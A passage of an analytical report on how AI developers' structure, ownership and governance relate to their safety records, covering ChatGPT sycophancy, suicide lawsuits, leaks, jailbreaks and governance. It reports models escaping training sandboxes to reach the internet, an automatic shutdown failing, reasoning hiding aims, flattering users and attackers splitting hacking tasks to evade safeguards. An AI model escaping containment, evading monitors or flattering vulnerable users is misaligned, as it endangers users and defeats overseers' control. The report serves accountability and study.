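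*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI decided to release an update to ChatGPT, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. OpenAI tested several versions on small groups of users, who preferred one called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong, but OpenAI released it anyway.

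The two accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew. The company wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some felt that the model was "slightly off". Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a clearer warning than it admitted. OpenAI also did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, while Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

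OpenAI acted quickly once users complained. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, two days after the release, and began withdrawing the model entirely on Monday. But it restored a version from late March that, by Altman's description, was also too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

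OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems such as deception and excessive flattery as reasons to block a release. The failure did not depend on who owned the servers, since a company using its own chips could make the same mistake if it judged an update by how many people return the next day.

### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the HH update, which it later withdrew, so that update cannot have contributed to his death.

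The family's main argument concerns OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT, which, according to their *First Amended Complaint*, originally told it to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI told it to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. The family alleges that OpenAI made both changes to keep people using the product.

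OpenAI published these rules, so outsiders can check the wording, but the wording does not establish the motive. A company could drop flat refusals because they can leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. The family's lawyers also point to Adam's growing use of ChatGPT after February. In *News Alert* (2025), they say that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 in April, and that the share with self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. This fits their theory, but Adam's condition could also have been getting worse for other reasons.

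The evidence about what OpenAI could have noticed is stronger. Its systems classed 377 messages in the conversations as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for signs of suicidal distress. OpenAI apparently had software that could recognise the danger but no process requiring anyone to act on it.

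After the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It later began searching for discussions of suicide and introduced alerts for parents. GPT-5, released that August, detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o in a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over many messages. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

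The family's amended complaint alleges intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference, which could increase the damages. To win on that basis, the family must prove that OpenAI knew about the risks and disregarded them, TIME (2025) reports. A court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine case among the lawsuits that California's courts are handling together. The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the judge agrees, the families cannot use the stricter rules of product liability law.

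One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced new safeguards following Adam Raine's death. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended conversations about suicide nor alerted anyone. If his account is accurate, those safeguards did not fix the problem.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida's attorney general filed a *Complaint* (2026) against the company and Altman on 1 June, and eight more states sued on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent.

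### A dangerous user whom OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems detected conversations about violence. The Wall Street Journal reported ten days after the shooting that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the police. OpenAI's leaders decided not to alert them because the company's threshold for a report was a credible and imminent plan to hurt someone, and they saw no such plan.

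OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It later found that the attacker had opened a second account despite the ban. Canadian ministers summoned its executives to Ottawa, and OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting users. It told the government that it would have reported the original account under the new rules. Altman apologised to the town in April.

OpenAI had a reason for its original rule, since a low threshold for reporting would send many harmless people's private conversations to the police. Its mistake looks worse because employees had examined this account and disagreed about it. Google and Meta have dealt with police over dangerous users for much longer, which might have led them to a better rule. But that experience comes from running large consumer services, which a company can do without owning chips.

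### OpenAI's escaped models and its two training pauses

OpenAI's containment problems in 2026 began with a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the company reported that the model had failed during limited internal use in ways its tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access to the model and used the failures to write new tests. The same month, its experimental models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test.

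The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, in response to the growing risks of internal testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it said it used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

OpenAI also set time limits for its staff and monitoring software. The software should alert internal teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must stop the run, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would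 learn to hide their aims.

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training on search tasks found a gap in its network restrictions and used it to reach a public chatbot service. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient.

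Monitoring software flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work. The run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the shutdown failed. If staff received the flag immediately, the run continued for five times as long as the August rules gave them to rule out a false alarm.

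OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but OpenAI's controls then failed to stop the model. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the incident exposed a gap in its controls.

After stopping the run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any work in which those models used tools. This pause was broader than the one in August. The company promised not to resume until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, with live internet access blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

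No regulator ordered either pause. California's investigation and lawsuit concern the July attack, and Iowa's October lawsuit includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Members of Congress have pushed for an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

OpenAI paused twice even though its independence probably made the pauses slightly more expensive. Google or SpaceX can rent idle chips to other companies, while OpenAI has large purchase commitments and no cloud business, although it can move some capacity to ChatGPT. Integrated developers also have such failures. In August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system because an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on US Representative Ted Lieu's website, describes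 that case and also mentions a recent security incident involving Anthropic's AI systems.

### Leaks and unauthorised access at Anthropic

In March 2026, Fortune found that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible. They included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model the company considered unusually dangerous because of its hacking ability. Anthropic removed public access after Fortune contacted it and blamed human error in setting up its publishing system. Five days later, it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. It again blamed human error and said no customer data had leaked.

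A more serious failure followed in April. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had been using it since the day it was announced. They gained access through an outside contractor's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond those systems.

The two leaks exposed plans and code, while the unauthorised access let a group use a dangerous model. That access undermined the main safeguard for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's control over who could use it. The group reportedly had no interest in attacking anyone. But a criminal or government group that got in the same way would have had more reason to keep quiet, so Anthropic cannot take much comfort from this group's behaviour.

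Anthropic learned about the exposed files from a journalist, and Bloomberg revealed the unauthorised access. This is a worse sign than the leaks themselves, because Anthropic asks the public to trust its control over dangerous models. Its use of a contractor contributed to the April failure, though Google and Meta use contractors too.

### Attackers' use of Claude

Anthropic has published several accounts of criminals and spies using its models. In August 2025 it reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand ransoms. That November it described a larger campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tried to hack into about 30 companies and government agencies and succeeded in a few cases.

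Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the November case. The attackers had posed as a security company doing legitimate testing and divided the job into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it. It also banned the accounts, warned the targets and contacted the authorities. Some security researchers complained that its report lacked the technical evidence other defenders would need to check it.

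The attackers were responsible for these crimes, but Anthropic's safeguards failed to detect a pattern across many requests. Any developer that sells a strong coding model is exposed to this problem. Google has reported government-backed hackers using Gemini, and OpenAI has published similar reports about ChatGPT, so the problem affects both integrated and independent developers.

### The suspension of Fable 5

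On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not comply without disabling both models for every customer, but its other models stayed available.

The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that someone had demonstrated to officials. It reviewed what it believed was the same technique and found it exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak.

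Anthropic also said that government testers, outside organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. It said it had never claimed that the model was immune to narrower ones. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw models over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the order after reviewing its security concerns.

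The quick reversal is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the order was a misunderstanding, but also with a real weakness that the company fixed in the meantime. The detailed public account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem. The order is therefore poor evidence of a safety lapse. It does show how vulnerable a company is when it depends on one family of models for its revenue. The same order against Gemini would have hurt Google, but Google would have kept its advertising revenue. Owning data centres would not have protected Anthropic, because the order concerned who could use the models.

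### Growth, suppliers and safety staff as causes

Pressure to raise money is a plausible cause of OpenAI's consumer safety failures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from investors and measured success partly by how often people used ChatGPT. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Raine family alleges that unnamed investors pressed OpenAI to release GPT-4o before finishing proper safety testing.

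OpenAI announced a $40 billion investment on 31 March 2025, 25 days before it completed the sycophantic update, so the timing does not fit a rush before a particular funding round. OpenAI was still under pressure because part of that money depended on a corporate restructuring, but a constant need to grow explains the decision better than a deadline does. Meta's advertising business gives it a similar incentive, so growth pressure does not distinguish independent developers from integrated ones.

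Reliance on suppliers explains fewer cases. Two examples are the contractor's role in the Mythos access and a November 2025 breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company, which exposed the names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers. Neither supplier rented out chips or data centres. No case with a known cause began with a fault at Microsoft, Amazon, Google or another large computing supplier. Meta's August incident came from an outside tester, even though Meta owns much of its infrastructure.

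A shortage of safety staff is harder to assess because the companies do not publish comparable figures. OpenAI had no sycophancy test and did not search for suicidal users, which suggests that its safety work lagged behind its growth. The eight states allege that it tested its releases too little and never fulfilled a promise to give safety research more computing. But in several of the worst cases, staff or monitoring software did notice the danger. The tone team doubted HH, employees debated the Tumbler Ridge account, and the software flagged the September escape. More staff might have helped, but these warnings failed because decision-makers overruled them or the shutdown system did not work.

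### What each company reported about itself

The table compares how the developers learned of their failures and how the public did. It leaves out the Hugging Face attack because California disputes OpenAI's account of its oversight.

| Case | How the company learned | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' doubts, then users' complaints | Users noticed at once; OpenAI explained within a week |
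| Death of Adam Raine, April 2025 | Systems had flagged messages; unclear when staff knew | His family's lawsuit, four months later |
| Tumbler Ridge account, June 2025 | OpenAI's own systems | The Wall Street Journal, eight months later |
| Long-running model, 2026 | Internal use at OpenAI | OpenAI's own report |
| Escape during training, September 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring, within 15 minutes | OpenAI's own report, within six days |
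| Espionage with Claude, September 2025 | Anthropic's monitoring | Anthropic's own report, two months later |
| Exposed files, March 2026 | A journalist | Fortune |
| Access to Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not established | Bloomberg |
| Fable 5 order, June 2026 | The government's letter | Anthropic's statement, the same day |

Both companies were more willing to report strange behaviour by their models and crimes by outsiders than mistakes by their own staff. Reporting the first two can even help a company by making its models look powerful and its monitoring look effective. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is an exception, but users had already exposed that failure, so the company could not have hidden it.

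Opponents have also used OpenAI's disclosures against it. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face in their complaints. The Raine family relies on OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT. Meta had comparable rules for its chatbots, but the public saw them only because Reuters obtained a copy. Before August 2025, a lawyer bringing the same case against Meta could not have quoted them.

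The details of each disclosed containment failure are more useful than a count, which would penalise the developers that monitor their training runs most closely. OpenAI revealed that its shutdown system had failed, a fact that made the company look worse and that outsiders could hardly have discovered.

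## What happened when a company's structure changed

A company's own past can be a better comparison than a rival. DeepMind has much the same leaders, offices and researchers before and after a reorganisation, while OpenAI differs from it in all three. If a company's safety practices changed soon after its ownership did, the change in ownership is a plausible cause. But laws, competitors and models change over the same months, so the comparison also needs companies that kept their structure. If their safety practices changed in the same way, the cause was probably something other than ownership.

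### DeepMind inside Google

Google bought DeepMind, then a four-year-old London start-up, in January 2014. Sifted put the price at $400 million, though other reports put it as high as $650 million. The sale gave DeepMind access to Google's money and data centres. DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale.

After buying DeepMind in 2014, Google left it largely alone for years. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash with letting the researchers pursue open-ended science without worrying much about revenue. DeepMind had no general-purpose model at the time of the sale, so its earlier safety practice is not a useful baseline. It is more useful to compare two periods under Google's ownership.

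DeepMind's managers tried to make their independence legally secure. They proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, according to a summary of a Wall Street Journal report (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work, and Google would decide how much freedom the lab had.

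In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT five months earlier, and Google had declared a "code red" in response. The lab's main job became Gemini. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites a former engineer who said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab but ended up building products for Google.

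Publishing research became harder at DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had toughened its internal review and put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it particularly hard to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products, often the work outside safety researchers most need. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing.

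The merger may have caused this, but competition can evidently produce secrecy by itself. OpenAI became more secretive without any parent company. In March 2023 it withheld the size, design and training data of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety.

The effect on release speed is less clear. In 2021 Google held back a chatbot that its executives considered unready, but in 2025 it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public 22 days before publishing a model card, which looks like a loss of caution. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by August 2026, but engineers interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) blamed the company's neglect of coding ability, so the delays are not evidence of caution.

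The same article has mixed evidence on whether integration gives a company room to wait. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, said that Google could do very well without the best model, while for OpenAI and Anthropic winning on models was "pretty existential". But an engineer at DeepMind described a long run of 60-hour weeks and a constant feeling of having to catch up. Google's other businesses do not seem to have eased the pressure on the people building Gemini.

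DeepMind introduced its first safety framework after the merger, when governments were asking for such rules. Closer integration therefore did not prevent more structured safety review, though there is little reason to think integration caused it.

Google has loosened its limits on military work. In 2018, after staff protests, it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees objected. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June and said the deal was the trigger. OpenAI signed a similar deal as an independent developer, so legal independence would not necessarily have led DeepMind to refuse. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI,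 Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

The latest step came in August 2026, when Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. He also took on a chief scientist role, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers said they feared the "firewall" between the lab and its parent was breaking down. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

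Staff departures are a poor measure of how much this loss of independence matters. Nolan reports figures from the data firm Zeki showing that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. But 21% went to Meta, which is also a large technology group, so they weren't leaving to escape one. Pay and the prospect of shares in a company about to go public explain many of the moves at least as well as a wish for independence.

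### xAI's data centres and its merger into SpaceX

xAI trained Grok 2 on chips rented from Oracle. It then built Colossus in Memphis, which began training models in the summer of 2024. Musk said that xAI was building the site itself because that was the fastest way to get it.

xAI's safety practice did not visibly change when it moved from renting computing capacity to owning Colossus. It had no safety framework while it rented, and it published only a draft about half a year after Colossus opened. The draft met a deadline that xAI had accepted in Seoul before it owned the site. After the move, xAI published the Grok 4 model card late and had failures in Grok's instructions in 2025, but its safety record had not been strong before the move either.

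The second change was SpaceX's purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). SpaceX said it wanted a "vertically-integrated innovation engine", according to TechInformed. For Grok, the merger added few layers of infrastructure, because xAI already had Colossus and X. It mainly added money. xAI's holding company had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue (Bloomberg, 2026, *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI*). If a lack of money had caused xAI's weak safety work, that work should have improved after February.

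The worst problems on record came before the merger. Law360 (2026) noted on the day of the deal that Grok's sexualised images had already led to a lawsuit from the influencer Ashley St. Clair and a demand from California's attorney general that xAI stop producing them. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing over his dismissal in September 2025, which he says followed his repeated complaints about Grok's safety. His account, reported in Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), is still an allegation.

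xAI's last framework before the merger, dated 30 December 2025, is a useful baseline. It allowed the release of a model that lied in just under half of the cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. xAI also presented Grok's public replies on X as a safety advantage, since staff could watch them and respond rapidly. By then xAI already knew that people were using those replies to make sexualised images.

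After the merger, xAI lost many of the people who might have improved this record. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure eight days after the deal. The next day Musk reorganised the company into four areas covering the Grok chatbot, coding, video and software agents. None was dedicated to safety, although safety staff could work in any of them. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told employees, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

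The departures had started earlier, however. By 12 February six co-founders had left, five of them within the previous year (Curry, 2026, *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*). Two former employees, describing xAI before SpaceX bought it, attributed the departures to disillusionment with Grok's sexual content and the lack of safety work, and one said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company (The Decoder, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*).

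xAI became more open in one new way when it joined SpaceX, which was about to list its shares. SpaceX had to tell investors about xAI's legal risks, and its May filing named the AI laws of the EU, California and New York, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). The listing also let critics appeal to prospective investors. Two former OpenAI employees and a group of AI safety nonprofits wrote to them about "unpriced risks" at xAI, as Encode recounts.

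SOC Investment Group complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX's amended June filing still did not tell investors that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, or that Musk had said in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" (Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*).

The remaining evidence is mixed. xAI's June framework barely differed from the December one, and the company stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. Yet Grok refused far more harmful requests in May 2026 than an earlier version had in November 2025. The merger can't explain these findings because it is too recent and was mostly a formal change.

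### OpenAI's move to several suppliers

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019, apart from an arrangement with Oracle that Microsoft joined in 2024. The exclusivity ended in January 2025, when OpenAI announced Stargate. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over new capacity until October 2025. A week after it ended, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. OpenAI gained bargaining power and some say over the design of its sites and chips, but it still owned little of the infrastructure it used, so this case compares relying on one supplier with relying on several.

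The old arrangement included a safety check that an ordinary supplier would not provide. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve powerful new models before either company released them. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Microsoft owned both the cloud and the search engine, so the incident fits the worry that companies with large products will rush new models into them.

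OpenAI's safety practice weakened in some respects after January 2025 and strengthened in others. It released deep research before its system card and GPT-4.1 without one, and it allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival did. By 2026 it was using more outside testers than any of the other four developers, and it twice paused training. The deep research release came only 12 days after the Stargate announcement, far too soon for a new supplier to have caused it. OpenAI also changed its legal form in October 2025, so even a clear change in safety practice that autumn would have had two possible causes.

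### Anthropic's growing ties to its suppliers

Anthropic published its first safety framework, which included the promise to pause, on 19 September 2023. Six days later, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion and become Anthropic's primary cloud provider. Google had invested earlier that year, and Microsoft and Nvidia followed in November 2025. Anthropic owned no large data centres at the start or end of this period, but its obligations to the companies that owned them grew greatly.

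Some of its commitments weakened as these ties grew. It dropped the general promise to pause in February 2026. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute had praised it for not training on users' data, but by December reviewers noted that it had begun training on that data by default. A company with high expenses has reason to make both changes, since a pause costs revenue and user data can improve a product.

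There is no sign that a supplier asked for either change, though. Anthropic justified the first by pointing to its rivals. Britain's competition regulator concluded in November 2024 that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic, although the two companies have signed much larger contracts since. Anthropic also held models back even as its obligations to cloud companies grew, which would be unlikely if those obligations controlled its safety decisions. It limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and on 30 November Amodei separately announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models.

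### Scores over three editions

The Future of Life Institute's index gives a rough measure of all five companies over time. The table covers three editions and omits the first, from December 2024, because its indicators were too different for comparison.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change, December to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
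| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |

Even these three editions differ. The number of indicators rose from 33 to 35 and then 37, and the number of reviewers went from six to eight and then seven. Between the last two editions, two reviewers left and Robert Trager of Oxford University joined. Given these differences, the changes for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind since December are too small to interpret.

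xAI's fall looks like the result one would expect if the merger had damaged safety. It is the largest among the five, and SpaceX bought xAI between the two dates on which the institute stopped collecting evidence, 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026. But DeepSeek fell even further, from 1.02 to 0.47, without joining a larger group. Z.ai fell by 0.24 and Alibaba Cloud by 0.11. The average fall for these three Chinese companies was 0.30, which leaves 0.22 of xAI's fall to explain. That remainder is small beside the differences among the three, so the merger need not have had any effect on the score.

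Another possible explanation for part of the drop is that xAI answered the company survey for the December edition but not for July's. The governance and information-sharing grades both draw on the survey, and one of the information-sharing indicators is whether a company answered it. These two domains account for roughly three quarters of the fall. xAI lost a full point on the institute's scale in each, going from a D to an F in governance and from a C to a D in information sharing. It lost only about 0.3 in each of risk assessment and safety frameworks, and its other two grades were already Fs.

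Meta did the reverse, and its largest gain was in information sharing, where its grade rose from D- to D+. It is unclear how much the survey contributed, because reviewers choose their own weights. Completing the survey also does not guarantee a better grade. In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute listed Google DeepMind's completed survey among the company's improvements, but Google's information-sharing grade fell from B to C.

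The two new indicators, on major incidents and military use, both belong to the current-harms domain. They could hardly have lowered xAI's current-harms grade, which was already an F. They may have contributed to the drop in Meta's grade from D+ to D-, since a reviewer cited the New Mexico verdict. Meta's overall score still rose because its grades improved in four other domains.

No change in Meta's integration explains that rise. The joint venture for its Hyperion campus dates from October 2025, before the evidence cutoff for the December edition. Its plans to sell cloud computing became public on 1 July 2026, after the cutoff for the next edition. Meta's new framework, its longer report on Muse Spark and California's SB 53 all came between the two cutoffs. But xAI came under the same law and fell, so the law alone does not explain the rise either.

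### Why DeepMind is the best test

DeepMind's history is the most informative of the four because ownership and day-to-day control changed at different times. For nine years, Google owned the lab while the lab's researchers published freely and pursued long-term science. The tighter publication rules and the rush around Gemini came only after Google made the lab responsible for the company's main AI product. This suggests that control over products matters more than ownership of chips or data centres, which Google had all along.

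xAI seemed to offer a cleaner test, with a known date and the same man in charge on both sides of it. But Musk already controlled both companies, and xAI already had its data centres, so the merger changed too little. OpenAI and Anthropic changed suppliers without becoming owners.

Even in DeepMind's case, the effect of integration on safety practices is hard to separate from that of competition, because the merger with Google Brain and the pressure from ChatGPT came within five months of each other. Rising competition then affected all five companies. Separating the two causes would require a lab that faced the same competitors but stayed separate from its parent company, and none of the five fits. The August 2026 reorganisation may help a little, since it changed DeepMind's reporting line but not its owner or computing resources, though it came too late for the July index.

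## Leadership, mission and legal control

The main alternative to integration as an explanation of safety conduct is control, meaning who runs a company, what mission they follow and who can stop them. The five companies differ less in who holds voting power than in their ownership of data centres. Founders hold most of the shareholder votes at four of them. Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1%, Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half at Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. A nonprofit foundation controls the fifth, OpenAI.

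A company's stated mission binds its directors only if it is backed by a legal duty that someone has the right to enforce. Leaders can choose to do more than the mission or the law requires, but they or their successors can later reverse that choice.

| Developer | Who can block a release on safety grounds | Who can remove them | Legal duty beyond profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board | The board can replace the chief executive; a trust elects four of seven directors | Public benefit corporation |
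| OpenAI | Company leaders; the board; the foundation's safety committee | The foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit |
| Google DeepMind | Google's executives | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can outvote | None |
| Meta | A leadership team | Nobody can remove Zuckerberg against his will | None |
| xAI | Nobody named in its 2025 framework | Musk | None since May 2024 |

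### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's board can replace the chief executive, who decides on releases. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors through a special share. Shareholders elect the other three. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the founders can decide those three elections alone, because the November 2026 stock market listing gave them a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, both in non-voting shares.

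The trust could lose its board majority. A board committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and let employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. In a serious dispute, the trust and the founders could therefore each have the support of three directors, and employees might choose the seventh. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

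To keep a board majority, the trust also has to keep its seats filled. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. By early October one of those seats was empty, which left three trust-appointed directors and three others. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force. The agreement that governs the trust is not public.

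Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees: the global health executive Neil Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Its independence is also limited in practice, since Tino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and later left to work for Anthropic.

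*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can block a decision only in special cases, such as when a risk report relies heavily on the danger of rivals' models. Their influence should grow if the founders leave. According to Lichtenberg, the founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it.

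### OpenAI's foundation and the events of 2023

OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after outside pressure. The business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety at both organisations. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the change, said the committee can halt a model's release. On paper, this is the clearest safety veto at any of the five developers.

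The foundation has a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trustees do not. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the change, and the Future of Life Institute notes that it will receive more shares if OpenAI reaches a valuation milestone. Delaying a release could therefore reduce the money available for the foundation's charitable work. The foundation and the business also began with nearly identical boards, although the safety committee's chairman sits only on the foundation's.

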